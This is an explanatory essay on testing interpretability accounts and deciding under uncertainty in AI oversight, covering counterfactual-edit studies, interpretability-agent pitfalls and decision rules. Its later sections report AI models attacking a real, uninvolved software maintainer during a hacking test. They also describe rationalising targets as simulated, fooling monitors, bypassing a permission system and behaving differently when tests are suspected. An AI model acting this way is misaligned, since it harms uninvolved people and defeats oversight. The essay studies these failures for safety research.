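Philosophers distinguish predictions, which nobody had verified when the theory was constructed, from accommodations, which had already been verified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that predictions support a theory more strongly than accommodations do. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* lists Leibniz, Peirce and Popper among predictivism's supporters, and Mill and Keynes among its opponents.

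Interpretability researchers don't need to settle that debate, because they usually choose an account after looking at the data. Suppose an analyst has the classifier's outputs for eight messages and tries 1,000 wrong rules, each with a one in two chance of matching any given output. Each rule has a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight, so about four of the 1,000 will fit by luck. Each of those four has only a 1 in 256 chance of also matching eight new messages. The first eight outputs are therefore weak evidence for whichever rule the analyst picks, but matching the next eight would be strong evidence. The date of the test doesn't matter, as long as the new outputs didn't influence the choice.

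New messages from the same source are still an easier test than edited ones. The first section's rule based on a stray formatting mark would keep passing on new messages as long as the mark happened to accompany A, but it would fail if someone deleted the mark and the output stayed the same.

### How CHIVE explains unexpected behavior

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) present CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system they built to run such experiments automatically on behavior that nobody had planted in the model.

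CHIVE first collects 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them, and writes a fixed yes-or-no question for deciding whether a response shows the behavior. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behavior. In each one, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model counts how many show the behavior. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

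In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B-IT to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving it as 2 to 9. The agent suspected that the names "max" and "min" were misleading the model. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. With "upper" and "lower", the error rate was 57%. The agent also tested rival explanations, and ruled out the surrounding code because the error was just as common without it.

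Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured results of the edits as the truth, not the agent's explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turn these results into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false if by at most 15. The false claims are hard to dismiss because each is a hypothesis the agent chose to test.

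For Gemma, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims. Karvonen and colleagues removed claims with a vague mechanism, edits whose effect they could not reproduce, and edits that changed more than one thing. After they also balanced true and false claims, 1,294 claims remained.

### Three tools that did not help

The study used these claims to test whether interpretability tools help predict what a model will do. An agent read the conversation and one claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some agents could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The agents could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict.

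The table shows the AUC for three models acting as the agent:

| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same when Karvonen and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning, and when they kept all 4,433 Gemma claims. When they changed the number of tool calls or tokens, the AUC for Opus ranged from 0.012 below the baseline to 0.004 above it. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. All four authors had helped to develop activation oracles, and three had worked on NLAs, so they probably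 knew how to use these tools.

### Why the tools did not help

The tools' outputs nearly always described both the behavior and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but almost never connected them. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behavior, the NLA passages that the agent read stated the causal link for only three. Looser hints appeared for 47% of those claims and 30% of the claims where the edit had no effect. But the hints mostly repeated what the agent could already see in the conversation, and adding them to its prediction raised the AUC by only 0.001.

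Tool outputs changed the agent's answers, usually toward predicting that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, so the loss and the gain roughly canceled out.

In one example, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behavior. The NLA's explanations were about listing famous streamers, and xqc is one. This plausible account led the agent to predict, wrongly, that changing the default would make no difference. An agent that saw only the conversation predicted correctly, because the name appeared only in the default.

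These results seem to conflict with earlier tests in which the same kinds of tools helped to find a secret word or a hidden motive. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that differences between the models explain this. In the earlier tests, researchers had fine-tuned the model to have a secret, which often shows up in the activations as a topic absent from the conversation. The causes that CHIVE finds are ordinary parts of the prompt, so they don't stand out.

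### What the result leaves open

CHIVE covers only behavior that an edit to the prompt can explain. Anyone who can run the model can check such an explanation by making the edit, but people need interpretability tools most when no such check exists. Karvonen and colleagues add, in their post on Anthropic's alignment blog, that most of the behaviors were fairly simple and that more sophisticated ones may have clearer representations. All three tools read activations, so methods that examine a model's weights or circuits might do better. Nobody knows the highest possible score either, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment.

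Even so, the result matters for claims that nobody can check. Anthropic's safety reports have included, for example, the claim that a model viewed its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the system had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate, which is a counterfactual prediction. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence until the tools do better on cases with known answers.

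A common defense of the tools is that they are for finding hypotheses, not for choosing between them. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviors from the original NLA paper to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, without mentioning the causes found with the NLA. In one, a model switched to Russian, and in another, a model ignored a wrong calculator result without saying so. For every behavior, the reported cause was among Claude's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. But if a model can list the right cause without any tool, choosing the right guess is the harder task.

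Karvonen and colleagues also trained two Qwen models on claims about their own behavior. Both became much better at predicting the effects of edits, about as good as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. In a separate comparison, after the same training, Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. The models therefore seem to have learned from the examples, not from special access to their own workings. Mayne and colleagues had concluded that such access exists, because a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. The two tests differ enough that both results could be right.

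### When an automated explainer already knows the answer

Researchers increasingly use language models to do interpretability work, and often judge the models by whether they reproduce published findings. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the parts of a network known to matter for a task, mostly attention heads. For each part, the agent proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and described what the part does. GPT-5 then compared these descriptions with those in published studies of six tasks. The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that read one fixed batch of results and could not run its own experiments.

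One of the six was the GPT-2 task of completing a sentence with the right name. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this task, it listed the relevant attention heads and their roles without running any experiments. The agent's work had not revealed this knowledge, because the agent never mentioned recognizing the task, rarely used the published terms, and made mistakes. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the study. For other tasks, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone, because researchers have described only a few kinds of mechanism so far.

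Haklay and colleagues mixed the agent's experimental results with shuffled ones to find out how much it relied on memory. Accuracy fell sharply once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent did use the evidence. With a smaller share of shuffled results, accuracy barely fell, either because the agent filled the gaps from memory or because the real pattern was still visible through the noise. This experiment can't distinguish between those explanations.

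Published descriptions can also be wrong. One study described a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent graded against that label would lose points for a reasonable answer that disagreed with it.

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that doesn't depend on a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published groups for the GPT-2 task scored 0.21, random groups −0.28, and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. The score checks only the grouping, since two interchangeable heads could both have the wrong description. Counterfactual prediction would test the descriptions too, by having the agent predict how removing a head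 will change the output on a new kind of sentence. No published study could supply that answer.

### Testing an account against a rival

An account can pass many tests if none of them uses an input on which it would fail. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) illustrates this with a program that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "doctor". In the imaginary training data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the program choose the masculine form could be detecting doctors, which would suggest bias, or men, which would not. Telling the two accounts apart requires testing the program on sentences about a female doctor or a man with another job.

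Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, turned this idea into a search procedure. They wanted to know which of nine networks recognizes handwritten digits most as people do. Ordinary digits were little help because the networks nearly always agreed on them. They therefore generated images that one network reads as, say, a 7 and another as a 3. In its simplest form, their score for an image x is

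c(x) = the smaller of p₁(7 | x) and p₂(3 | x)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign. The score is high only if both networks are confident and they disagree, so whatever a person sees in the image counts against at least one of them. Often it counted against both, because the image looked like no digit at all. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) used the same approach to compare six networks as models of how people judge the similarity of faces. With controversial faces, one network matched people significantly better than the other five.

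For the email classifier, the procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the claim and its range. "For all email, the classifier outputs yes when A is present, and no otherwise."
2. Name a rival. The 20 misses in the first sample all contain B, which suggests "yes when A or B is present". If there are no misses, the analyst can look for cues that usually accompany A, or ask a language model for alternatives.
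3. Find inputs on which the two accounts disagree. They agree on messages with both cues, with A alone and with neither, so only messages with B alone are useful.
4. Record both predictions, then run the test. The analyst can take messages with neither cue, forge the sender's address and change nothing else. The claim predicts no and the rival predicts yes.
5. Report every failure, including those of the account that wins, and how many rivals and inputs the analyst tried.

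The classifier outputs yes, so the claim fails. The rival account fits this result, but it may still be incomplete. "Yes when A is present, or when B is present without C" makes the same predictions unless a test message also contains C. Whether a message can refute a claim also depends on which inputs the claim covers. A bizarre message that no one would send can refute a claim about all possible inputs, but not a claim about ordinary email.

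### How many cases a test needs

If a share p of inputs are exceptions to an account, the chance that n random inputs include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one exception, that number has to be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

If exceptions occur in 2% of inputs (p = 2%), we need to test 149 inputs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing one. We need 2,995 if they occur once in 1,000 inputs, but only nine if they occur in 30% of them, as in the classifier's new setting. For rare exceptions, the number of inputs needed, n, is roughly 3/p.

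An analyst who sees an exception only once may overlook it, since one miss in 149 still leaves 99.3% agreement. Choosing which messages to test makes exceptions more likely to appear and harder to overlook. Every message with B alone is an exception to the one-cue account, so a single one refutes it. Even if only half of the chosen messages triggered the exception, five of them would give a 97% chance of seeing it at least once.

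Cases the analyst picks don't show how common exceptions are, and they reveal only the kinds of exception the analyst thought to look for. A random sample helps with both problems. If 149 random messages contain no exceptions, the analyst can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 2% of messages from that source.

Another complication is that language models' responses vary. If a behavior occurs about half the time, the difference between two rates measured on 30 responses each has a standard error of about 13 points. A 15-point change could easily be chance, while a 50-point change is nearly four standard errors. This is a good reason for CHIVE to leave out edits with effects between 15 and 50 points.

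### Typical errors and the cheapest tests

Each test below can expose the error beside it, but passing the test doesn't prove the account.

| Kind of summary | Typical error | Cheapest test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for a model's outputs | Omits a second cause | A few inputs on which a rival rule disagrees | Forged sender addresses |
| Highlighted words | No better than random words | Score random highlights too | Attention highlights in fact-checking |
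| SAE with low reconstruction error | One direction hides the loss of content | Recompute the error without PC1 | Qwen-2.5-7B |
| SAE latents with high label scores | Equally high scores where the model learned nothing | Repeat on a null model | Random versions of Pythia |
| Low-rank summary | Drops a small direction that matters elsewhere | Run the reduced model on shifted inputs | Deeply nested brackets |
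| Curve in a plot of components | The method creates the pattern | Reverse random steps and plot again | Random walks |
| Sparse probe | Tracks a concept that usually occurs with the intended one | Test examples that separate the two | Periods in AI-written text |
| Feature label | Too narrow or too broad | F1 on ordinary text from several sources | BERT's neuron 221 |
| Single feature as a cause | Works through a normally dormant pathway | Patch the whole component | Name order in GPT-2 |
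| NLA explanation | Contains false details | Compare details with the text, since changing one claim barely affects the reconstruction | The performer's real name |
| Model's own explanation | States a principle the model doesn't follow | Change a detail that the principle treats as irrelevant | Swapped men and women |
| Automated agent's explanation | Repeats a published finding | Ask for the answer before any experiments | Heads in the GPT-2 name task |

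## Whether oversight should rely on the simplest adequate account

People who oversee AI systems often have to decide whether to release or restrict a model before anyone fully understands it. Suppose they have a short, reassuring account of its behavior that nobody has managed to refute. The argument for relying on it has three premises:

1. The account has passed every test that anyone has run.
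2. Among the accounts that pass, the simplest is the likeliest to be true.
3. An account that is likely to be true is good enough to act on.

The first premise can be true but mean very little, because it depends on which tests people ran. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The count of four is now better supported than the count of three was, because the wider search had a much better chance of proving it wrong.

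Evaluation awareness also limits what a passed test can show. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested whether Claude models undermine safety research. It couldn't rule out evaluation awareness, and warned that good results don't show that the models would never undermine such research in real use.

The second premise is weak for the reasons in the section on simplicity. The economist Charles Manski adds a different objection in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026). He points out that defenders of Occam's razor rarely ask whether choosing the simplest hypothesis leads to good decisions. Milton Friedman, for example, thought that scientists should use criteria such as simplicity to choose among hypotheses that fit the data equally well, and admitted that the choice was partly arbitrary. He didn't explain why they should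 choose only one instead of reporting what each one predicts.

The third premise is the most problematic, even if the other two are true. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Manski cites Heather Douglas's example of studies that test whether dioxins harm animals. Too many false positives lead to overregulation and too many false negatives to underregulation, so the standard of evidence must depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Someone who is 90% sure of an account can use it to choose which latent to study next, but may need to be much surer before using it to decide whether a model can work without supervision.

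### What a further test is worth

Let p be the probability that an account is right, L the cost of acting on it if it is wrong, c the cost of a further test, and s the share of wrong accounts that the test catches. The expected losses are

without the test: (1 − p) × L

with the test: c + (1 − p) × (1 − s) × L

Suppose an account has a probability p = 90% of being right, an error causes a loss of L = 100, and a test that catches s = 80% of wrong accounts adds a loss of c = 2. The expected loss is 10 without the test and 4 with it (2 from the test itself and 2 from the wrong accounts it misses). The test reduces the expected loss when (1 − p) × s × L is greater than c, which in this example means when p is below 97.5%.

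The answer depends heavily on the cost of an error. The table keeps confidence at 90% and changes only that cost:

| Cost of an error | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with the test | The test pays if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 75% |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 97.5% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 22 | 99.75% |

If the account passes the test, confidence in it rises from 90% to 97.8%. A second test of the same quality would not quite be worth running if the error cost is 100, but if it is 1,000, it would be worth running up to three such tests in a row.

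These figures assume that the test never rejects a correct account and that giving up a wrong one causes no loss. In practice, people who reject an account have to do something else, such as delay a release. If that alternative causes a loss of 10 and the test wrongly rejects a tenth of correct accounts, the expected loss with the test rises from 4 to 5.7, and the test is worth using only if confidence is below about 96%.

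The figures also depend on the assumptions that the 90% is accurate and that the test catches 80% of the wrong accounts that survived earlier tests. The second assumption is harder to defend, because a new test that resembles the old ones will tend to miss the same errors. If it catches only 10% of the remaining wrong accounts, the expected loss is 11, which is worse than not testing.

### Did the model think its target was unreal?

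In 2026, AISI tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, it took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe case, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

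The model had described the people it was attacking as part of the exercise, which suggests that it attacked because it thought its target was not real. This simple account is fairly reassuring, since it implies that the model would have stopped if it had known the truth. It was also hard to judge at first. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI's early statement that the evidence on what the model believed was "a mixed picture".

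Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the account by replaying the incident from just before a key step. On long tasks, a model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from this summary and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue while another program imitated the internet, so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

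With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, including all 25 with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays.

These results are strong evidence against the reassuring part of the account, that knowing the truth would have stopped the model. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the model believed its target wasn't real, because the researchers could change the summary but couldn't directly change the model's beliefs. The model's answers to direct questions don't settle this either. When the researchers asked about the maintainer after every turn of the replays with 16 clarifications, the model answered more often that the maintainer was simulated as the task went on. It may have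 returned to that belief while it worked.

Either way, the account is no longer reassuring. If the model knew that the target was real, a mistaken belief can't explain the attack. If it came to believe the target wasn't real despite 16 clarifications, its beliefs about who is real do little to protect real people. In many of the replays where models attacked, their reasoning never mentioned possible harm to real people, so some attacks may not have depended on any belief about the target.

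The replays are limited because they all start from one incident and much of the evidence about belief comes from the model's own words. The gap between words and behavior also depends on the question asked. Six of seven models often continued the attack in conditions where they said it would harm a real person, but only three clearly did so in conditions where they said the maintainer was real.

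Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 carried an attack to its final stage in 60% of runs, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. That shared result doesn't establish that the two models are equally safe, because their written reasoning gave different reasons for holding back. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. A more capable model could overcome the obstacles, and OpenAI's later models did attack more often, at rates of 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated.

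Opus 5.5's clean record also has two possible explanations. Anthropic's newer models may be better aligned, or better at recognizing when their alignment is being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much each factor contributed to the improvement.

### Low risk for two different reasons

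The same problem arises when people assess the overall risk from a company's models. Anthropic claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and it didn't think Anthropic's report came close to ruling out misalignment.

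So "the risk is low" can rest on either of two accounts: the models wouldn't cause a catastrophe, or they couldn't. For a simple illustration with invented numbers, let the risk be the chance that a model tries to cause serious harm multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries:

| Account | Chance it tries | Chance it succeeds | Risk now | Risk if a stronger model succeeds half the time |
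|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly aligned | 0.5% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| Mostly incapable | 20% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 10% |

Today's risk is the same in both rows, so a decision about today's model alone doesn't depend on which account is right. But anyone who uses the same assessment to approve the next model needs to know. If the risk is low mainly because the model's ability is limited, the assessment no longer holds once that ability improves.

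Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims about what its models can do covertly and how likely they are to be misaligned. It also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. This structure lets a reader accept the conclusion while rejecting one of the reasons for it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reaches a similarly divided verdict on another section. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

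### Four policies

One policy is to use simple accounts only to generate hypotheses. Even an unreliable tool can be useful for this, because a wrong hypothesis wastes at most the experiment that refutes it. For example, an NLA helped Anthropic trace why its model switched to Russian, although many claims in NLA explanations are false. The developers of CHIVE recommend similar caution about causal claims in safety reports.

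However, an overseer who won't rely on an imperfect account of a model still has to release, restrict or withhold the model, and whichever of these happens by default does some harm too. If withholding a useful model causes a loss of 40, and relying on an account that is 90% likely to be right causes an expected loss of 10, a rule against acting on unproven accounts causes an average net loss of 30. This loss recurs with every such decision, because nobody ever completely proves an account of a large model.

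Overseers could instead accept simple accounts when little is at stake. The table of error costs supports this, since with an error cost of 10 and 90% confidence, the test costs more than it saves. This is risky because people reuse accounts. A researcher may accept "this latent detects deception" to choose the next experiment, and a colleague may later build a monitor on it. Small losses can also add up. If 1,000 teams rely on the same account and each would lose 1 if it were wrong, the total loss from an error is 1,000, although no single team has a good reason to run the test. Anyone who accepts an account because little is at stake should record which decision it was good enough for.

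A third policy is to validate every account, however simple. Simple methods produced many of the errors described in earlier sections, including smooth curves from random walks and probes that detected punctuation. Complicated methods can be trustworthy if they have a good record on cases with known answers. Because this policy bases trust on evidence instead of appearance, it is the best of the four where good tests exist. It is wasteful for trivial decisions. It also gives little guidance on claims about hidden goals, because the known answers come mostly from models that researchers trained to have a secret, and methods that succeed on those models may not work on others.

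Manski's approach starts from the accounts that remain after testing. In econometrics, a quantity is partially identified when the data and credible assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value. Manski recommends reporting the whole range and choosing an action with all of it in mind. One way to choose is minimax regret. The regret of an action under an account is

regret = cost of the action if the account is true − cost of the best action if the account is true

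The rule selects the action whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose a reassuring account and one rival both fit everything known about a model:

| Action | Cost if the reassuring account is true | Cost if the rival is true | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without monitoring | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Release with monitoring | 10 | 45 | 10 |
| Withhold | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Minimax regret favors release with monitoring. Maximin, a more cautious rule, is based only on the worst outcome of each action and favors withholding the model. That saves 5 if the reassuring account is false but gives up a great deal if it is true. An overseer who is 90% sure of the reassuring account and minimizes expected loss would release the model without monitoring, for an expected loss of 10 compared with 13.5 with monitoring. Minimax regret makes sense when nobody can defend the 90% figure, and in this example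 it gives the same answer as minimizing expected loss whenever confidence in the reassuring account is between about 14% and 85%.

Manski also considers dividing a population between two options. Suppose a company can give each task to its old model, whose value per task is 0, or to a new one, whose value per task is between −30 and +10. Using only the new model risks a regret of 30, and using only the old one risks 10. Giving the new model a quarter of the tasks limits the regret to 7.5, whether its value turns out to be −30 or +10. This supports gradual releases when harm grows in proportion to use, but not when a single failure could be catastrophic.

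AISI's response to its incident shows the appeal of acting before the cause is known. It improved the security and monitoring of its tests while the investigation continued. These measures make sense whatever made Mythos 5 attack because, as AISI notes, a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

The main weakness of minimax regret is that it covers only the accounts on the list. Manski acknowledges that decision theory doesn't deal with possibilities nobody has thought of. Adding one extreme account can also determine the result. Suppose someone adds an account under which releasing the model leads to a loss of 200, with or without monitoring, while withholding it still leads to a loss of 40. The rule's recommendation then changes to withholding, however far-fetched the new account is. Manski answers that the list should contain only credible accounts,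 but people can still disagree about which accounts are credible.

### When someone gains from the account

Each of these policies relies on accounts from people or models, and some of these sources benefit when others believe a reassuring account. A reassuring account from such a source deserves less trust than its fit and simplicity would suggest, because the source might have offered it even if it were false.

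A "safe" verdict can be weaker evidence when its source benefits from it, and the likelihood ratio measures how much weaker. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model's action was safe. A neutral observer calls safe actions safe 90% of the time and unsafe ones safe 10% of the time, so a "safe" verdict from this observer raises the chance to 90%. A source that benefits from the verdict calls safe actions safe 95% of the time and unsafe ones safe 80% of the time, so its "safe" verdict raises the chance only to 54%.

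This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favored reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model complete its task. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 12% of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 treated the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial environment, although 2026 was the actual year. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". Because they knew the maintainer was real, they may have been less likely to notice bad arguments for that conclusion. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

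Such reasoning can also mislead the systems meant to catch it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. They recommend that evaluators count harmful behavior as evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation.

Developers, too, have an incentive to prefer reassuring accounts, which make it easier to release a product. Without lying, a company can stop testing once it finds a reassuring account, or publish the most reassuring of several that fit the evidence. Outside review helps, as with the fourth incident, which Anthropic discovered while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic's disclosure of that incident is more credible than a reassuring statement would be, because the company had little to gain from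 inventing it.

The value of a review depends on its terms. Anthropic could veto METR's October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions, but a veto could still keep unfavorable reviews from the public. For the November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. That disagreement makes METR's later agreement that risk was low better evidence.
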